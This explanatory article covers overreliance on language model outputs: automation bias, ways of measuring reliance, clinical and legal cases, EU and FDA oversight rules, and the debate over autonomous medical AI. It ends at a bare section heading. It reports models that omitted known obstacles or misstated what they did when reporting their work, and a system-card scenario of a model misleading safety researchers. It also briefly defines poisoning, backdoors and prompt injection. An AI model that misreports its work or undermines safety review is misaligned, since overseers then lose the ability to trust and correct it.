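# Overreliance on language model outputs as a vulnerability

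## What depending on a model's output means

Overreliance on a language model means accepting its output when it is wrong. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Systems built on such models (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known) now draft legal briefs, summarise patient records, write software and answer office email. People usually act on this output without redoing the work behind it, so they also act on its flaws, including any that someone else has deliberately put there.

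An early, well-documented example comes from a lawsuit in New York. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight, used ChatGPT to look for precedents. It produced several court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz asked whether one of them was a real case, and ChatGPT answered that it was. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without looking the decisions up. Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the judge could find them, and the judge fined Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm $5,000.

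The invented decisions were hallucinations, which are fluent outputs that are false or have no support. The lawyers who used them were overrelying on the model. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines overreliance as "users accepting incorrect LLM recommendations". It also cites a narrower definition, which counts only cases where the person would have chosen better alone. The wider definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require guessing what the person would otherwise have done.

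The opposite mistake, rejecting an output that is right, is underreliance. Psychologists have found tendencies in both directions. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the reverse. As Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, people abandon a simple algorithm after even minor mistakes and punish it more harshly than they would a human adviser. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means accepting outputs more readily where they are likely to be right and checking more where they are not.

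### Four outcomes

For any single output, the model is right or wrong and the person accepts or rejects it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Model wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance means accepting a model's wrong answers, so the overall rate of agreement with the model cannot measure it. Suppose a model answers 100 clinical questions, 80 of them correctly, and three doctors each accept 80 of its answers. Dr Adams accepts exactly the 80 correct ones. Dr Baker accepts 80% of the answers regardless of their content, which comes to 64 correct ones and 16 wrong ones. Dr Chen accepts all 20 wrong answers and 60 of the correct ones. All three agree with the model 80% of the time, but Adams accepts 0% of the wrong answers, Baker 80% and Chen 100%.

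In symbols, let *p* be the share of outputs that are right, *a* the share of right outputs that the person accepts, and *b* the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts. Agreement is then

*A* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Overreliance is *b*, the share of wrong answers a person accepts, and underreliance is 1 − *a*, the share of right answers they reject. The error rate of person and model together depends on both, and on how good the person's own answers are. Knowing only the overall acceptance rate *A* and the model's accuracy *p* leaves one equation with two unknowns, which at best gives a minimum for overreliance. For example, a doctor who accepts 90 of 100 answers when only 80 are right must have accepted at least 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The problem gets worse as models improve, because if a model is right 99% of the time, a person who catches every error and a person who catches none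 can differ in agreement by a single percentage point.

Average trust is also a flawed measure because it doesn't capture behaviour. Liu and colleagues treat trust as an attitude that may lead to reliance, and reliance as an observable action. A high score on a trust questionnaire may be justified if the model is very good, but it doesn't show what the person did when the model failed.

Anthis and colleagues had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents per success. Mean bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone indifferent to risk who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell as failures rose, but much too little, and they were lowest relative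 to the tool's expected value when it had failed least. Some of the shortfall may be doubt about one's own skill, since participants had to write the prompts themselves. Because participants bid before seeing the new output, the bids measure only willingness to use the tool, and a person who bids low may still accept a faulty diagram.

### Measuring reliance

To find *b*, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, so they usually plant the errors themselves. Liu and colleagues did this with 77 participants, who worked with a chatbot built on GPT-4 and could also use a search engine. The three tasks called for different kinds of checking: common sense for ranking items by their importance for survival, the source text for summarising an article, and web search for planning a trip. The researchers inserted plausible false statements into the chatbot's replies and measured overreliance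 by how far those statements shaped the final answers.

The researchers also logged participants' clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. Participants who let little misinformation through tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Those who let more through copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's replies. Some who relied heavily on the chatbot hesitated, asked it a follow-up question and then accepted the false statement anyway, which is nearly what Schwartz did. The set-up probably pushed people towards acceptance, because participants were instructed to use the model and needed its help to meet the time limits. That doesn't necessarily make the experiment unrealistic, since many offices and clinics work under the same two conditions.

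To measure underreliance, researchers also need to count how often people reject outputs known to be correct. An experiment that contains only wrong advice can't measure this, and someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score in it.

Neither count reveals whether the model changed anybody's mind. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may have been about to make the same one. Some experiments therefore collect an answer before the advice and another after it. Among cases where the person started out right and the advice was wrong, the share who switch is overreliance in the narrower sense. Where the person started out wrong and the advice was right, the share who refuse to move is underreliance. For numerical judgements there is a standard ratio, the weight of advice:

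(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

A doctor who puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees the model's figure of 60% and settles on 50% has moved 30 of the 40 percentage points toward the model's figure, which gives a weight of advice of 0.75. A drawback of this method is that committing to an answer first makes people think before they see the advice, which they often don't do in ordinary use.

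All of this fits errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, better than errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The Avianca brief was an error of commission. An error of omission would occur if a model left a drug allergy out of a summary of a patient's history and the doctor therefore never asked about it. The summary would contain no false sentence to catch, and nothing in it would prompt the doctor to ask about the allergy.

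Omissions matter more as people hand work to agents, which are language models that plan and take actions through software tools. Often people read only the agent's closing report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most other alignment tests they did about as well as that model, and extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A similar problem was reported in GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned release OpenAI had dropped in September. Mint's *OpenAI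 pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, lists among the reasons that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had and had not done.

### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text from the fragments before it. It learns the pattern of a court citation very well because citations appear constantly in the millions of documents it is trained on, but a particular case may appear there once or never. When the model has little information about a case, it still predicts text in the same way and produces something that looks like a citation. The grammar and confident tone come from the common pattern, so they don't show whether the model has learned the particular fact.

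Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which users mistook fluency and length for accuracy, and models retracted correct answers when users challenged them. Asking a model "are you sure?" is therefore a poor check, whichever way it answers. Success on hard tasks also does not guarantee success on easy ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because the systems answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image.

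A model can also decline to answer, and leading models differ widely in how often they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of 3,000 factual recall questions in areas that include health, law and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and declined questions. This is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are false. In April 2026, for example, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more* gave GPT-5.5's accuracy as 57%, then the highest of any model, and its hallucination rate as 86%. Out of every 100 questions, it got 57 right and about 37 wrong, and it declined or partially answered only about 6.

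In late October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). In November it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). OpenAI's models had earlier improved on an older version of the test, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The 59% does not show that they have since got worse, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

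Someone deciding whether to accept a model's answer needs to know how often the answers it gives are wrong. The benchmark's net score, which is roughly right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, is 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong, and Opus about 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus recalled more, but about one in five of the answers it gave was wrong, compared with one in fourteen for Carbon, so a user who accepts every answer is worse off with Opus. The questions are deliberately hard tests of recall, and a model that can look things up has an easier task.

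### Errors and tampering

The errors described so far are unintended. A compromise is deliberate tampering with a model, its training data, its inputs or the software around it. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden misbehaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input, for instance in a web page it reads, that the model follows as an instruction when it should treat it as data.

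The result of an attack may look exactly like an ordinary mistake to the user. Liu and colleagues planted false statements to represent hallucinations, outdated facts and prompt injections alike. But an attacker can choose which cases go wrong, and can pick the ones people are least likely to check.

### How a fault gets into the record

Suppose a model drafts the note of a clinic visit and writes "no known allergies" for a patient who is allergic to penicillin. The doctor, who is running late, signs it, which turns the model's guess into an entry in the medical record under the doctor's name. Many hospitals would call this arrangement safe because it has a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve an output before it takes effect. The pharmacy's software later compares a new penicillin prescription with the record and finds no conflict. Months later, another model summarises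 the record for a second hospital, where nobody has reason to suspect that the line began as a guess.

A cascade is the spread of one fault through the later steps, people or systems that build on it. Adding another model as a checker may stop a cascade, but this is less likely if the two models have correlated errors, meaning they go wrong on the same cases more often than expected by chance. The people involved may also become worse at catching faults through deskilling, the loss of unaided ability that can follow regular use of automated help.

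In the Avianca case, ChatGPT's fabricated cases passed from Schwartz into a filing that LoDuca signed and submitted to the court. They were caught there because the opposing lawyers had every reason to look them up. Clinics and research laboratories have no opposing counsel. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, in a passage thezvi quotes, describes how a model could give researchers misleading accounts of experiments which, if they survived review, would weaken the safety measures for later models. OpenAI plans against this scenario but does not report that it has happened.

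### Four views of the danger

People who work on these problems disagree about which part of this path to worry about. Advocates of human oversight want a person to stay in charge of decisions that matter, and they work on helping that person check the model's outputs. Others answer that when a model is already more accurate than its reviewers, the reviewers' corrections make the results worse. Some people in computer security treat every model output as untrusted, regardless of who is more accurate, so that no output can do much damage before something independent has verified it. Some researchers think the greatest danger is that everyone uses similar models, so the same mistake can happen in thousands of places at once.

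## The case for keeping a person in charge and helping them check

Supporters of human oversight want people to check important decisions rather than just sign off on them, because a reviewer who approves everything offers no protection. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that good design can combine high levels of automation and human control. The World Health Organization recommended in 2021 that people stay in control of medical decisions, and the American Medical Association defends a similar position against advocates of autonomous AI. Regulators in the European Union and the United States have written parts of this view into their rules.

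### Why a person should decide

When a treatment goes wrong, the patient needs someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. Sánchez argues in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that an identifiable, licensed clinician is accountable for a decision made without AI, while responsibility for a model's output is spread thinly among developers, hospitals and users.

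The person named as responsible for a decision must also be free to reject the model's output. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and rest solely on automated processing. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, cite official guidance on what counts as human involvement under this law. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

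People also know things that nobody told the model. Holm and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicted which hospital patients with pneumonia would die. It classed patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals routinely send them to intensive care, where the treatment improves their chances. A doctor who knows this would see that treating them as low-risk could kill them. Doctors can also find out what a patient fears, who looks after them at home and what they want from treatment. Sánchez counts this as a human advantage but labels it a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. The advantage may shrink as hospitals give models more of the record and let them question patients.

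Finally, Bengio and colleagues report that the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is, so overreliance is not a fixed human trait. Designers and managers control all of these factors, and researchers have spent forty years trying to work out how they should use that control.

### From control rooms to clinics

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied operators in process plants, where computers were taking over the routine work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to people. Those tasks usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

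People are bad at monitoring. Vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is also difficult because skills fade without practice, and a plant in trouble needs a more skilled operator than usual. Operators who ran a plant by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone called to an emergency has no time to do this. A doctor who approves a model's plan for a patient they have never examined is in much the same position.

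Bainbridge recommends supporting people in the control room with alarms for rare events, automatic systems that "fail obviously", and regular practice at the controls or on a simulator. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how the people left in it will perform. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so when a person accepts a wrong output, the cause may lie in how the job was automated.

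False alarms are a common reason for disuse, and designers cause them by setting alarm thresholds without considering how rare a condition is. Suppose 10 patients in 10,000 have a dangerous condition, and a warning system detects all 10 but also goes off for 5% of the healthy patients. It will go off about 510 times, and only about 2% of those alarms will be real. With the threshold set this badly, it is reasonable for nurses to learn to ignore the alarms.

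In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for trust that matches what the system can do, which sometimes means less trust. They distinguished calibration, the overall match between trust and ability, from specificity, whether trust differs between parts of the system and between occasions. Dr Baker, who accepted 80% of a model's answers regardless of their content, had well-calibrated trust in a model that was right 80% of the time. But that trust had no specificity, so Baker still accepted most of the wrong answers.

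*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from several fields, with a focus on software that advises clinicians. Most research showed that such software improved performance overall, but often did not account for the new errors the software introduced. In one study, clinicians abandoned a correct decision for wrong advice in 6% of cases. A hospital would accept that if the advice corrected more mistakes than it caused, so the total effect has to be measured along with the bias.

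### Why people stop checking

A hospital case from before language models shows how strongly people can be drawn to trust a machine. A doctor ordered Dilantin, a seizure drug, but the screen of the automated medicine cabinet showed diltiazem, a heart drug. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, the nurse noticed that the screen disagreed with the patient's medication record, which was correct, but believed the screen. By the next morning the patient had dangerously low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

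One explanation for overreliance is falling vigilance, which would mean that better systems get less scrutiny. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper, reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Automated advice reportedly has the strongest effect when the machine labels a case normal. A wrong answer then leads to an error of omission, because nobody looks further.

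People may also accept a model's output because doing so saves effort. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes acceptance as the mental path of least resistance. It cites a study of software that reads heart tracings, in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably.

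Some overreliance is a reasonable response to how rarely a check finds an error. If a model is wrong once in 100 answers and a proper check takes five minutes, a doctor who checks everything spends more than eight hours for each wrong answer. If the checks catch only half the errors, the doctor spends nearly 17 hours for each one caught. The doctor puts in the time, but most of the benefit goes to the patient. Each improvement in the model also makes checking look less worthwhile.

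The remaining explanation is that people with heavy workloads defer to the system. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor treating a patient with chest pain in a busy emergency department. Hospital guidelines tell her to use an AI system that she believes is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system gives one condition a 76% likelihood, the condition fits the symptoms, and she starts treating it. The patient actually has one of several other conditions that the system gave a combined likelihood of 11%, and the treatment is dangerous for people with that condition. Holm and colleagues suggest that overruling the system may have felt to her like overruling a senior colleague on the phone.

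Experience doesn't reliably protect against overreliance. PSQH describes conflicting findings: confidence in one's own judgement reduces reliance on technology, but familiarity with the technology can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts.

### What is different about language models

Older clinical software often ran on rules that a doctor could read and disagree with. Holm and colleagues give the example of a program that orders a chest X-ray if the patient has a temperature of at least 38.5°C and coughs up green sputum. A language model instead gives a fluent explanation that may have little to do with how it arrived at the answer. The explanation resembles a careful colleague's reasoning, so people may read it less critically. Sánchez thinks fluent language may make automation bias worse, but nobody has tested this directly.

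Language models also use the same confident tone for every subject. Users of a drug-interaction checker can learn how reliable it is because it does only one task. But a chatbot may summarise a guideline correctly and then get a dose wrong in the same tone, which makes it hard for users to develop the specific trust that Lee and See described.

No one can write a complete list of the ways a language model fails. Airlines can train pilots for known instrument faults, but a model that handles any request can fail in ways that no trainer has seen, and these failures are part of ordinary use rather than rare emergencies. Bainbridge had already noticed that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general strategies for dealing with one.

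Sometimes a language model influences people without making a recommendation they could reject. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot, and both their text and their own opinions moved towards the opinions the chatbot suggested. A reviewer who looks only for false statements would miss this influence.

These are reasons to expect more overreliance, but language models also give reviewers new ways to check an answer. A doctor can ask the model for its sources, the strongest alternative diagnosis or the test that would tell two diagnoses apart. It takes experiments to find out whether people use this help and whether they then notice errors.

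### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act mentions by name automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage as well as AI in many medical devices. It requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of this tendency. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

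None of these duties applies yet. Lawmakers moved the start date for uses such as hiring and triage from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, at 2 August 2028. A system already in use by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened the rule on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures that support such understanding. Lawmakers gave the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

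A 2016 American law excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device, provided it does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. The software must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026. The FDA replaced that version with another on 29 January.

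The later version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), uses automation bias to explain the independent-review condition. It says the bias gets worse in urgent situations because the user has no time to consider other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the condition. FDA would regulate a tool that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours, but not one that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from routine data. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) criticised the 6 January version for leaving unclear which decisions count as time-critical.

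FDA recommends that developers describe their method, data and test results in plain language, and that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data. These recommendations are not binding. FDA supervises software that fails the condition as a medical device, rather than banning it. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the more software is a "black box" to clinicians, the more likely it is to become a medical device.

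For a language model, "the basis" probably has to mean the evidence for a recommendation, because no doctor can follow the calculations that produced it. A doctor can open the guideline that the model cites and compare it with the patient's record. But the legal condition concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a product could meet it even if the doctors who use it are too busy to open the guidelines.

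### A duty without the ability

That gap is the most serious problem for this view. A law that requires someone to oversee a model doesn't make them able to do it. Bainbridge concluded in 1983 that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Companies install a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether it has decided well.

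*Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many patients a doctor sees in an hour. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with suitable competence, training, authority and support, but does not specify how much time they need. Making overseers aware of the bias is also a weak remedy on its own. Holm and colleagues write that various measures can reduce automation bias but none can reliably remove it.

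Their junior doctor is also a problem for the argument from responsibility. She might be at fault under ordinary negligence law, even though her employer told her to use the system, gave her reason to trust it and left her little time to think. Holm and colleagues propose compensating patients without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. If that works, patients can be compensated without a doctor's signature on every output, so the case for requiring one depends more on whether the doctor catches errors.

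Supporters of oversight can accept these objections and reply that they apply to empty oversight. An organisation can give reviewers time, evidence and the authority to refuse, and then test whether they catch errors. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, would make institutions responsible for this. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, describes his proposal as requiring an institution to justify and evaluate an AI system, then submit it to democratic review and approval.

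Bengio and colleagues list several measures that researchers have proposed, including more accountability for decisions, tasks that keep users mentally engaged, and "reliance drills". In a drill, an employer could mix known errors into a reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer accepts, to gauge overreliance directly. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling staff afterwards which errors were planted might prevent this loss of trust. Bengio and colleagues add that how well these measures work depends heavily on context, and that people often hand work to AI because it is convenient.

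Supporters of this reply commit themselves to acting on the results. If reviewers still miss the errors with more time and better tools, their approval should no longer count as a safeguard. The FDA already takes this position on urgent decisions. It regulates software that gives advice a doctor has no time to check.

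## The case that human review makes a good model worse

A hospital whose reviewers keep missing errors could stop asking them to review. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argued for something close to this in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, in August 2026. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote the essay with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who has investments in OpenAI and other AI companies.

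Robert Wachter heads the medicine department at the University of California, San Francisco. In the book *A Giant Leap*, he expects doctors aided by AI to provide the best care, and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and colleagues reverse his ranking for the cognitive part of medicine, which excludes surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures.

### The premises

The first premise is that language models already match or beat doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives some of the evidence. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9% of the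 302 they worked on. Physicians who judged 159 simulated consultations rated the history-taking of Google's AMIE system favourably 85% of the time, against 50% for doctors. Of 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system solved about four times as many as doctors, although the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

These observations are mostly of performance on written or simulated cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), which compares such studies, warns that they don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care. In one 2023 randomised trial of real patients with type 2 diabetes, those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

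The second premise is that once AI alone consistently beats people alone, it also beats people and AI together. Emanuel and colleagues base this on a pooled analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, and on the history of chess. An unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 programs playing alone had overtaken the best teams of human and program. These are also observations, but expecting the same in hospitals is an extrapolation, because a chess program has the full position and a medical model often has only some of the relevant information about a patient.

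The third premise is that reviewers add errors by overriding correct answers. Roughly three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion have found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice, even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. These studies observed how people behave, and it is an inference that this behaviour explains why doctors working with AI do worse than AI alone.

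Emanuel and colleagues expect the gap to widen as models improve and doctors lose skills, and they think superior autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. The first forecast seems likely to hold. Most of the studies they reviewed did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the results probably understate what current models can do. It is harder to predict how much of this ability will carry over from test cases to real patients.

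### When a reviewer lowers accuracy

The argument depends most on the third premise. A reviewer who approves everything wastes time but leaves accuracy unchanged, so review lowers accuracy only if reviewers overturn correct answers.

As before, *p* is the model's accuracy, and *a* and *b* are the shares of right and wrong answers that the reviewer accepts. Let *r* be the chance that a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer replaces it with the right one. If each case has one right answer, accuracy after review is

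*F* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*r*.

Review therefore improves on the model only if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*r* > *p*(1 − *a*).

The left side is the share of cases in which the reviewer fixes an error, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A hypothetical doctor might overturn 5% of the model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and correct 70% of the wrong answers they overturn.

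| Per 1,000 cases | Model 80% accurate | Model 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fixed | 56 | 28 |
| Right answers spoiled | 40 | 45 |
| Accuracy after review | 81.6% | 88.3% |

The doctor behaves the same way in both columns, but improves the weaker model's results and worsens the stronger model's. Review breaks even when the model is right about 85% of the time. If the model is right 99% of the time, even a doctor who fixed every error would do net harm if they overturned more than about 1% of the right answers.

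The formula also shows that the second premise does not always hold. A doctor who is less accurate than the model overall can still improve the results by overriding it rarely and in the right cases. For example, a doctor who knew why the pneumonia algorithm rated asthma patients as low-risk could override it for those patients. The pooled experiments measured how well people have chosen such cases so far, and better tools or training might help them choose better. The formula counts all mistakes equally, whereas a hospital might accept several unnecessary tests to prevent one death.

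According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Wachter, one of the essay's critics, agrees that human involvement sometimes makes the result worse, but thinks patients will still need people to deliver a grave prognosis or guide them to the right choice.

### Dividing the work

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research also think that combining doctors and AI has had disappointing results, but they would give each a separate job. In a 2025 *Radiology* editorial, quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI*, they argue that merging the two into one process can lead to both automation bias and "automation neglect", the tendency to disregard the software's advice.

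*Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the researchers' three ways of dividing work between AI and radiologists. In the "AI-first" model, software prepares the clinical background from the patient's records and a radiologist then interprets the scan. In the "doctor-first" model, the radiologist begins the diagnosis, and software writes the report and recommends follow-up. Under "case allocation", AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest, depending on how complex and clear each case is. For example, software might clear normal scans and send only abnormal ones to a radiologist. A trauma centre could use the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and switch to doctor-first when teaching trainees.

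Under these arrangements radiologists spend less time second-guessing the software's conclusions, but they still rely on the software. A summary that leaves out an earlier cancer may mislead the radiologist who then reads the scan. If software clears a scan that shows a tumour, nobody looks at the scan, which is an error of omission. Rajpurkar says current evidence supports neither full integration nor complete automation. The two researchers want pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. They also suggest that independent bodies certify how well a system works in clinical practice, which goes beyond the FDA's usual review.

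People can also set limits in advance instead of reviewing each output. In 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which gives insulin doses to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a Hindustan Times article by Rajiva Gupta, a doctor in Gurgaon, India, presents it as an example of limited autonomy.

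### Making institutions responsible

Other critics of human review would keep the doctor but stop treating the doctor as the final safeguard. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an ultrasound. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may have unnecessary and harmful treatment. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document their reasons and reassure the patient, and they may be liable for delaying cancer treatment if the tool was right. The extra work and the risk of liability give the doctor a reason to accept the warning whether or not it is correct.

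Toro-Tobon and colleagues call it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex systems. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a review that draws on their article, recommends multidisciplinary committees to govern AI, continuing audits of the algorithms, and a role for users in designing the systems. It also calls for outputs that are easier to verify and accountability rules that do not shift all the legal liability onto front-line doctors.

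*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a separate article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, starts from studies in which AI alone outperformed people who had access to the same AI. Many of those people had never used an advanced system, so inexperience may partly explain the results. The article calls for research on retraining, redirecting or replacing clinicians, including studies of patients in live clinical settings, and does not assume that replacement is the answer.

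In the *Lancet* viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the organisations that design and deploy medical AI should carry more of the liability, and that communities should have the authority to suspend harmful systems. They note that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that continuous human review is unrealistic.

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, comes closer to Emanuel's position. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price wants regulators to test AI systems with minimal clinician oversight. A product would then have to be safe without a skilled reviewer to correct its errors, which matters most in places with few doctors.

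### The AMA's reply

The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), released the same week as the essay, accepts that individual tasks will change, but keeps physicians responsible for clinical judgement and for stepping in when technology fails a particular patient. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, answered the essay directly in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He said that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department.

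TecnoAndroid reports that Whyte also criticised the evidence because many of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and some did not support the essay's claim. Whyte cited a 2026 study in *Nature* which found that most patients could not communicate with language models well enough to benefit from the information the models could provide. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the forecast concerned the next four years.

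The criticism of the evidence is the stronger part of Whyte's reply. Patients may well want a doctor to explain a diagnosis and help them choose a treatment, but a doctor can do both without the power to overturn the diagnosis. Under the AMA's framework, physicians help define "where human oversight remains essential", which suggests that it isn't essential everywhere. That is hard to reconcile with the policies AMA members adopted in June 2026, which call physician oversight essential whenever AI is used in patient care.

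### Liability, unusual cases and unnoticed faults

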